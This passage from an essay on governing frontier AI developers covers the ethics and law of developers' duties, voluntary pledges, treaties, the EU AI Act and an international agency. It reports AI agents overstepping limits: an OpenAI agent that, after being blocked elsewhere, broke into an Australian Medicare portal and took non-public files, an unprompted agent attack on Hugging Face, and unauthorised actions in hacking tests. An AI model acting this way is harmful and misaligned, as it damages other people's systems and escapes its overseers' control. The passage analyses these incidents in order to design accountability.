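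A shared danger may not be enough to make the members of a community of AI developers and states owe each other anything. If two cities on one estuary fear the same flood, both gain by building a barrier together. But if the richer city then raises its own quays and becomes safe, it no longer has an interest in the barrier, while the poorer city is as exposed as before. If the richer city still has a duty to help, that duty must come from something other than the danger, which the two no longer share. Similarly, a state that acquires excellent cyber defences may lose interest in protecting countries that have none.

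Coeckelbergh considers an argument that accepts this limit and follows Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people leave the state of nature out of self-preservation. On this argument, all countries will be worse off without common rules on AI, so each should agree to a minimal contract for its own sake. Coeckelbergh suggests that moral and contractarian arguments together may be the realistic way forward. The contract alone, however, protects only countries that can offer something or make a threat, so a country with no developers, chips or large market can expect little from it.

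Even powerful developers with a common interest may not act on it together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard game theory puzzle to the American developers. Suppose two developers would both rather develop AI slowly. Each gains customers by pressing on if its rival slows down, and loses customers by slowing down if its rival presses on. Each therefore presses on whatever the other does, and they end up in a race that neither wanted.

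Shared danger can still create a duty once somebody has acted to reduce it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. If five developers delay a dangerous kind of model, and a sixth takes their customers while enjoying the safer internet that results, the five can object that this is unfair. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can place others under an obligation by giving them benefits they never asked for. His objection helps a developer that never wanted the restraint, but not one that publicly called for it.

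Developers also differ from port cities because they make the models that others fear, whereas the cities did not cause most of the sea-level rise that threatens them. A developer owes those people care because it endangers them, and would owe it even if it faced no danger itself. Shared danger is a good reason for developers and states to talk, and it may motivate them better than philosophy does. But their duty towards anyone whose safety does not affect their own has to rest on people's equal worth.

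### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the most developed statement of what companies owe to people, though they cover every kind of business and were not written with AI in mind. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them after six years of research and consultation. They give states a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and require both to provide victims with a remedy. Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" because international human rights law does not generally bind companies directly. The responsibility rests instead on what society expects of companies, and it applies everywhere, even where a state is unable or unwilling to fulfill its own duty.

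Suppose a developer sells a model to a foreign police force, which uses it to pick out protesters for arrest. Before the sale, the developer should have investigated how the customer might use the model and consulted the people at risk, or groups that know their situation. The principles call this due diligence, and it continues after the sale. The developer must act on what it finds, check whether its measures work, and report on them.

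Its next duties depend on how closely it is involved in the harm. If it caused or contributed to the arrests, for instance by adapting the model to recognise faces in a crowd, it should stop and help repair the damage. If its product is only linked to the arrests through the customer, it should use whatever influence it has over the police and consider ending the contract, but it does not have to compensate the protesters itself. When a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible.

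These principles cover much of what the Kantian and the utilitarian ask for, and in more practical detail. They are weaker on warning, because a duty to report how a company handles risks demands less than a duty to warn a particular hospital that it is in danger. They also set no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable, which is the hardest question about a model that will most likely do no harm but might do an enormous amount. They do not generally require the home state to regulate what its companies do abroad, only to make clear that it expects them to respect human rights there.

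### What people have asked for AI, and of whom

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This remains the clearest promise companies have made not to impose grave risks. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. People in other countries would share the risk but have no guaranteed say in how much of it is intolerable.

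Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In that earlier encyclical, Leo XIII told employers to pay a just wage and states to protect workers. The date suggests a similar approach to AI, which begins from the worth of the person and puts duties on those who hold economic and political power. A pope cannot fine a developer or withdraw its licence, but he speaks to Catholics in almost every country, which no regulator can do.

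Employees of the developers have also called for action, though more from a government than from their employers. Their letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

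The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomes the letter and stresses that its signatories are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. According to a count he reproduces from the day it came out, signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it binds neither of them to anything.

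Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that advanced AI may well destroy humanity, objected that the letter describes the danger too mildly. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. The comparison works even if his numbers are far too high. The letter says that society may need the option to buy time, but it does not say that anyone is wrong to impose the risk in the meantime.

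Amodei comes closer to saying so. In his September essay he calls it reckless to build AI too fast and argues that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. One of his reasons is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He wants every frontier developer to act as if this incident had happened to it. He asks developers to admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei had good reason to stop there, since the other steps depend on people he does not control.

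The replies to Amodei's plan show how much of the community exists so far. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk expressed his support in three words, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) recounts. Governments were less supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports. A plan can protect everyone from a dangerous model and still favour one side in a contest, and the other side will focus mainly on its own disadvantage.

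### Whether companies keep their pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

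A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights, because the study counted only public information and companies have reasons to keep security measures secret. But outsiders cannot criticise or trust measures they cannot see, so low disclosure is itself a failure in a moral community.

Later assessments are also unfavourable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had campaigned for a pause in AI development, published an expert panel's grades for eight developers. The best was a C+, and none received more than a D for its preparations against threats to humanity's existence. The Seoul commitments have a mixed record. The evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with a published safety policy in 2025, although twenty had signed the commitments. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments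 by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a timely safety report. Google maintained that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the new version, Anthropic put more weight on published safety plans and risk reports, which commit it to openness but not to pausing training.

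From the Kantian premise, this reason is a poor one. If a model exposes people to a danger they could not agree to, another company's willingness to do the same does not make it acceptable. From the utilitarian premise, the reason could be good if Anthropic's presence at the frontier lowers the total risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it does, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says the companies then take much more interest in those practices. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing on both safety and capabilities draws its rivals into both races. No one has measured which effect is larger.

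Even a utilitarian should worry about what happens if every developer adopts the policy of pausing only when it has a significant lead over all the others. Only one developer can have such a lead at a time, so at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, since keeping it wouldn't put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals. But each developer would need to know whether the others had really stopped.

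Pauses remained possible after the pledge was dropped. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability, though both companies were also said to be working on more powerful models. In his November essay, Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a serious written commitment from a chief executive, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether that point has come while it prepares to sell its shares to the public.

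## Writing obligations in law that reaches companies

Anthropic can judge for itself when it must stop, because nobody could take it to court for judging wrongly. In a legal community, members could be taken to court for such a misjudgment, and they have to follow a rule even if they find the reasons for it unconvincing.

Suppose a group of states wants to require any developer that discovers its model has broken into a computer system to tell the system's owner within 72 hours. The states could sign a treaty, and each could write the rule into its own statutes. They could set up an international body that deals with developers directly. Or developers could promise in a contract to follow the rule and let independent arbitrators decide whether they have kept the promise. The rule could be worded the same way in all three cases, but if a developer said nothing for a month, a hospital whose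 system the model had broken into would have to complain to a different body in each case, and sometimes no body would be obliged to hear the complaint.

### Treaties that states turn into national law

A treaty normally binds only the governments that join it, and each then passes a statute that binds companies. The Anti-Bribery Convention, adopted in 1997 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shows that this can work. Until 1999, German companies could claim tax deductions for bribes to foreign officials. The convention required every party to make such bribes a crime, and in 2008 Siemens paid American and German authorities about $1.6 billion to settle bribery cases. The weakness is that only a public prosecutor can bring such a case. When President Trump paused American enforcement in February 2025, a competitor that had lost a contract to a bribe could not prosecute in the government's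 place.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also manage the risks and give people an effective remedy if an AI system leads to a violation of their rights.

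The convention is not yet in force. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, in May. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is fully bound only once it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the European Union is not a member state. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last ratification it needs came on 10 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May.

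Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, suggests why governments have been slow to ratify the first binding treaty on AI. Parliaments and ministries need longer to approve a treaty than a minister needs to sign one. Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties would also interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. Signatories already benefit from a reputation for supporting the treaty.

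Even once in force, the convention would leave governments much freedom in how they regulate companies. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party only has to "address risks and impacts", and it declares how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, and the European Union will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", which it has not specified. A developer could therefore face detailed duties in Norway and much looser ones in Ukraine, with both governments complying with the convention.

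The convention also excludes national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It does not apply to research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no provisions specifically for the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, and that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

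A person harmed by a developer would complain to an authority in a country that has ratified the convention, under that country's law. A government that thinks another has failed in its duties can only negotiate or use some other peaceful means that both accept. The Conference of the Parties may help them settle, but it is not a court and cannot punish anyone. No one can bring an international claim against the developer. A government can leave the convention a little over three months after giving notice.

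The Anti-Bribery Convention was stronger because it required governments to make bribery a crime. A treaty containing the 72-hour rule should likewise require every party to impose that exact duty on its developers, and to let a foreign owner of a damaged system complain to the developer's home regulator.

### Contracts with an international authority

The law of the deep seabed lets an international body deal with a company directly. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and no state or company may claim any of it. A company that wants to look for metals there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a state party to which it is tied by nationality or control.

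If the company breaks the rules, the Authority can fine it in proportion to the offence, and for serious and persistent violations it can suspend or end the contract. The company can challenge these decisions before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. Except in an emergency, the Authority must give the company a chance to challenge a penalty before it takes effect. Either side can also take contract disputes to commercial arbitration. A state party can bring a case against another state party or the Authority, and courts in every state party must enforce the Chamber's decisions.

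The company thus has duties and standing in its own name, but no vote on the rules. People who live from the sea do not have that standing. If mining sediment fills an islander's fishing grounds, she cannot bring a claim before the Chamber. She has to sue in a national court or persuade a government to take up her case.

Nauru, a Pacific state of some 12,000 people, sponsored one of these companies and worried that it might have to pay far more than it could afford for damage the company caused. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Chamber what a sponsor's obligations are, and the Chamber answered in an advisory opinion in February 2011. A sponsor must do its best to make the company comply, but it is not automatically liable for everything the company does. Doing its best requires laws and active supervision, and a contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor also has duties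 of its own, such as taking precautions and making the company assess the environmental impact.

If a sponsor has done all this and the company causes damage anyway, the sponsor owes nothing. If the company cannot pay in full, the victims may go without compensation. The Chamber suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. It also refused to set a lower standard for poor states, because companies would then look for the least demanding sponsor, just as shipowners register their ships under flags of convenience.

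An AI version could work similarly. A developer would sign a contract that includes the 72-hour rule, and its home state would sponsor it. An international authority could fine a developer that failed to report, and other states could take a sponsor to court if it never checked the developer's compliance. The Framework Convention provides no court for such cases.

The developer might not sign, because it doesn't need title from an international authority to train a model. Mining companies go to the Seabed Authority because they need secure title to metals, which no single state can give them, and banks hesitate to finance a mine without it.

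Even on the seabed, a company has tried to bypass the Authority. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, hold exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining in March 2025, when the company announced it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 statute allows its government to license American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 the subsidiary filed a new application, after the government merged the procedures for exploration and mining.

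The Authority's secretary-general objected, and in July 2025 its Council called for an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. But the American subsidiary has no contract that the Authority could end, and the Chamber cannot hear a case against a state outside the convention. The remaining leverage belongs to states that joined. The Authority could act against the subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Japan, where the company plans to process the metals, may not recognise rights to minerals taken in breach of the convention.

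An international AI authority would have the same weakness from the start, since most frontier developers are based in the United States, which stayed outside the seabed regime. The authority's contracts would bind developers only if member states made holding one a condition of access to something developers need, such as chips, data centres or customers.

### Contracts that end in arbitration

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Bangladesh had a building code but enforced it badly. The foreign clothing brands that bought from the building's factories did not employ the workers and had little reason to fear a lawsuit from them.

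Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with dozens of brands. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs, agree on terms that made the repairs affordable, and stop buying from any factory that refused.

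The Accord was binding because a union could bring a claim against a brand. The claim went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and brand seats and a neutral chair supplied by the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the case to arbitration. Under a 1958 treaty, courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards, so a brand could not escape one just because the factory was in Bangladesh and its head office was in Europe.

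In 2016 the two federations used this right against two brands, whose names the arbitration rules kept secret. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers repair the factories in time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The cases went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, where the arbitrators ruled in 2017 that the cases could proceed. Both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair more than 150 factories. By 2018 the factories had fixed most of the hazards that the engineers had originally found.

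The Accord bound only brands that chose to sign. Walmart and Gap set up their own programme instead, in which the unions had no such claim. The Accord ran for five years, so the unions had to negotiate its successors. Workers could report a dangerous factory, but only a signatory could start an arbitration.

A similar agreement for AI would need someone to do what the unions did. Hospitals, banks and public agencies could sign a contract with developers that lets any signatory bring a claim if a developer breaks the 72-hour rule. A large hospital group might get developers to agree to this by refusing to buy from those that have not signed. But an AI agent can break into the system of an organisation that has never bought anything from its developer. The garment workers were not parties to the Accord either, but they had unions that could afford lawyers and gather evidence. An AI agreement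 would need an existing or new body to do the same for organisations that have not signed, with the right to see the developer's logs.

### Rules for everyone who sells in a large market

Lawmakers can set conditions for selling in their market that apply to a foreign developer even if it refuses to sign a contract and its home state stays out of a treaty. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. A developer based outside the Union must normally appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact.

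All these developers must document how they built the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act relaxes some of these duties for free and open models. Developers of the most capable models must also look for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office of the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

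If a developer breaks these rules intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover T, the ceiling is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €40 billion, 3 per cent is €1.2 billion, and that is the maximum. Three per cent of turnover equals €15 million at a turnover of €500 million. Below that point, the maximum fine is larger relative to the company's size, so the smaller developer could be fined 7.5 per cent of its annual turnover, compared with at most 3 per cent for the larger one.

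If a fine were the only penalty, a developer might take a forbidden shortcut that it expected to bring in more than eleven days' sales. But the Commission can also order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and losing the European market would cost a global company much more than the fine. The fine is based on worldwide turnover, so a developer cannot shrink it by booking its European sales elsewhere.

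Only the Commission can impose these penalties, and the developer can ask the Union's Court of Justice to review them. A company that builds products on the model has a right to lodge a complaint. Someone in Nairobi who lost the money in her bank account to criminals using the same model has no comparable right, although she may benefit if the developer makes the model safer for everyone.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission received its power to fine these developers only a year later, and models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. No fine has become public, which is unsurprising in the first few months. The law allows a fine of €1.2 billion, but it is not yet clear how the Commission will use that power.

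Supporters of the Act have long hoped for what *Silicon Sovereigns* calls the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide. This is plausible for safety testing, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has little reason to test it less for Brazil. It is less plausible where a developer can easily offer Europe something different. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Even if European law protects people elsewhere, they have no vote on it.

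American states can use their markets in the same way. New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. Such a law is useful mainly for the information it produces. It may be short-lived, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

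### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, a case that can be checked against each of these laws. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, after another agency's website had blocked it from non-public data, the agent turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved non-public files.

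OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The files contained aggregate figures, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

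Australia might first consider prosecuting. It and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which provides for extradition, exchange of information and joint investigations, as Trend's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai ratifies Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* notes. Each party must make illegal access to computer systems a crime, so Australian police could have asked their American counterparts for OpenAI's logs. However, the treaty refers to intentional access, and it makes companies liable for crimes that people commit on their behalf or are able to commit because the company failed to supervise them. OpenAI maintains that the access was unintentional, and there is no sign that any employee told the agent to break in. An agent can therefore do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without any person having committed a crime.

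HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states flatly that the agent broke no current law. That may be true, but neither the government nor anyone else has tested it. The article also reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A court might have found that an employee was reckless, or that OpenAI's supervision was so poor that the company itself was at fault.

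Australia could not punish the delay either. OpenAI and Anthropic both told its parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). Of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI's home state of California has required incident reports since January 2026, but mainly for incidents that kill or injure people or reveal a catastrophic danger. Companies send these reports to California's emergency office, not to the foreign owner of a website.

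The government could have sued OpenAI for damages in an Australian court. It would have had to prove that OpenAI was careless and that this caused a loss the law compensates. The government's main loss was probably the time its staff spent investigating and making repairs, and a judgment for that amount would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size. The patients whose treatment was counted in the statistics had even less to claim, as long as nobody could identify them from the files.

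Australia also had no good legal claim against the United States. Under general international law, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct only in certain cases, such as when it directed the company. A state can also be at fault if it knowingly lets its territory be used to harm another state, but there is no evidence that the US government knew. No treaty makes the United States responsible for its AI developers as the Outer Space Treaty does for its space companies.

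The Framework Convention would have added little. Australia has not signed it and the United States has not ratified it. If both had been parties, they would have had to exchange relevant information about risks, including risks from research, and Australia could have asked for negotiations. But the agent was an internal system, so the research exemption might have applied. Australia would have had to argue that testing the agent on the open internet could interfere with human rights. That argument is reasonable in general but harder to make about a set of aggregate figures.

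Nobody had set up the other two routes. Under a regime like the one for the seabed, Australia could have reported OpenAI to an international authority and brought a case against the United States for poor supervision. Under a contract like the Accord, a body acting for public agencies could have taken OpenAI to arbitration. The AI Act did not help Australia because it protects the European market, and even in Europe it is doubtful whether copying some statistics would count as a serious incident.

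Australia could only complain. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern", and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. Infobae reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing, and that this allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Criticism, the sanction of a moral community, had some effect. But it came after at least four intrusions into Australian government websites, and OpenAI can relax its monitoring whenever it likes.

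On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One of them, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks the government only to "consider" mandatory incident reporting with a deadline, though some headlines said companies would have to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) rightly points out that the review creates no new duty. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027 under which a regulator could test models and impose large penalties. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties, which gives them less reason to hide a break-in for fear of a fine.

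The review also raised the possibility of a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious wrong. Britain has had this kind of offence for bribery since July 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not need to find a person who intended the break-in. The offence would need careful drafting. Chesterman recalls that, under a literal reading of the American computer crime statute of 1984, people could go to prison for sharing a password with their spouse. An offence that covered every unexpected action of an AI agent would be just as excessive, and developers might respond by searching their logs less thoroughly.

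Australia would also have to collect its penalties, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so the regulator could reach only what OpenAI owns or earns in Australia. Australia has about 28 million people, compared with some 450 million in the European Union, so a developer facing a very large fine could threaten to leave. Australia would be in a stronger position if it adopted the same rule as other countries, because a developer could not escape the rule by leaving one market.

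Under the 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia about the break-in by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, because it knew by 12 August. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between 19 June and 12 August, since the clock starts only when the developer finds out. This also gives developers a reason not to look for break-ins. The rule therefore needs a second duty, to monitor agents while they have access to the internet. Every government also needs a contact address that someone checks at night.

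None of this will help with the June hack. A new criminal offence should not apply to earlier conduct, and Albanese called the hack minor. The government has not published the review's findings, so Australians cannot judge how well OpenAI or their own agencies behaved. OpenAI has apologised and is not expected to face legal consequences.

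## Giving states and companies a common place to decide

Australia can pass a law on break-ins by AI agents, but it had no say in OpenAI's decision to test an agent on the open internet, and the law will not give it a say in the next such decision. It would have a say as a member of a political community, but it would then have to comply even when the other members outvoted it. For that reason, states have joined such communities rarely and mostly for narrow purposes.

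### How much power to put in one place

A world state would be the simplest way to govern AI. It would license every developer, and no developer could threaten to move abroad. Cloots wanted one for security, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other defenders argue nothing weaker could distribute wealth justly across the world. But if the world state licensed a dangerous model, no other country could refuse the model, and an engineer who lost her licence for criticising the government would have nowhere else to work.

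In a federation, states hand over only some of their powers. Fichte thought sovereignty had layers, so states could transfer the part that concerns their relations with each other and keep the rest. A federation might license AI models that can attack foreign networks, while each state decides whether its schools may use chatbots. The boundary between federal and state powers tends to move. In 1942 the US Supreme Court let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because home-grown wheat affected the national market. Nearly every use of AI affects some market or network abroad, so the founders of a federation should expect its powers to grow too.

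States are more willing to create bodies with a single purpose, such as aviation safety or the prosecution of war crimes, because they give up less and can leave one body without leaving the others. AI has many initiatives of this kind but no central institution. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) call the result a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements without a clear hierarchy. They cite a count of 166 AI initiatives launched by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. With so many bodies, a developer can cooperate with whichever one demands the least, and each body can assume that another is handling a given danger.

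Under Pogge's dispersed sovereignty, people would divide their loyalty among political units of many sizes, and none would dominate as the state does now. A frontier developer would answer to different units for different decisions. A town could decide how much water a data centre may use, a nation whether its doctors may rely on the model, and a world body whether a model that can shut down power grids may be released. The weak point is disputes over which unit has the authority to decide. If the town refuses water to a data centre that the world body has approved, someone has to settle whose decision counts, and whoever does so holds much of the power that Pogge wants to disperse.

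### Who should have a say in a release

In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the political theorist David Held argued that national democracy assumes the people who elect a government are the ones who live with its decisions. Cross-border trade, pollution and finance have undermined that assumption. His remedy, cosmopolitan democracy, keeps national parliaments and adds institutions above them, such as regional parliaments, cross-border referendums and eventually a world assembly. He proposed assigning each issue to a level by asking how many people it affects, how severely, and whether a lower level could handle it.

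Held's tests rest on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. Suppose a Californian developer is about to release a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could use it to attack hospitals in any country, and no single government could protect them all. By Held's tests, the decision therefore belongs at the global level, though this leaves open who gets a vote.

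If criminals can get the model, hospital patients are among the people affected. If the developer holds it back, those affected include the patients of other hospitals, which would have used it to find and repair their own flaws. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can list the voters first. Goodin described this circular problem in 2007 and concluded that the vote would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

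Counting everyone equally can also let small benefits to many people outweigh serious risks to fewer. The release might give a billion people a slightly better assistant but endanger the lives of ten million who depend on an old power grid. If each person had one vote, the billion could outvote the ten million. Weighting votes by what people stand to lose would protect the ten million, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and the developer could claim that its own stake is very large.

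Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it, either. Nozick imagined four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects them all deeply, but none of them gets a vote on it. A rival developer that would lose customers to the new model is in the suitors' position. The hospital patients are in a different position because the release would endanger them, not merely disappoint them.

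The principle works better for general rules than for single releases. A decision about a release may have to be made within days, whereas a rule can take a year. The decision may also depend on a flaw that voters cannot examine without attackers learning of it too. In the Seoul commitments each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, but people at risk could help to set such thresholds in advance. They would not all have to vote. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly drew 100 people from around the world by lottery to deliberate on climate change before the COP26 summit in Glasgow. Governments were free to ignore that assembly, and one on AI would have more influence if governments had to adopt its thresholds or publicly give reasons for rejecting them.

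### Five proposals for AI

Most designs for an AI institution copy an existing institution in nuclear energy, physics or defence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases several such designs on the premise that training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so whoever controls the chips can decide who may train. Belfield admits that his designs lose much of their appeal if developers learn to train these models without large concentrations of chips.

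The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sets standards for nuclear facilities, inspects them, and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Belfield's International AI Agency would do the same for frontier AI. Member states would agree on safety standards for training. The agency would check whether companies and governments followed them, and would spread access to AI's benefits. Developers would have no seat, but in return for submitting to inspection they could deal with one set of standards instead of a dozen.

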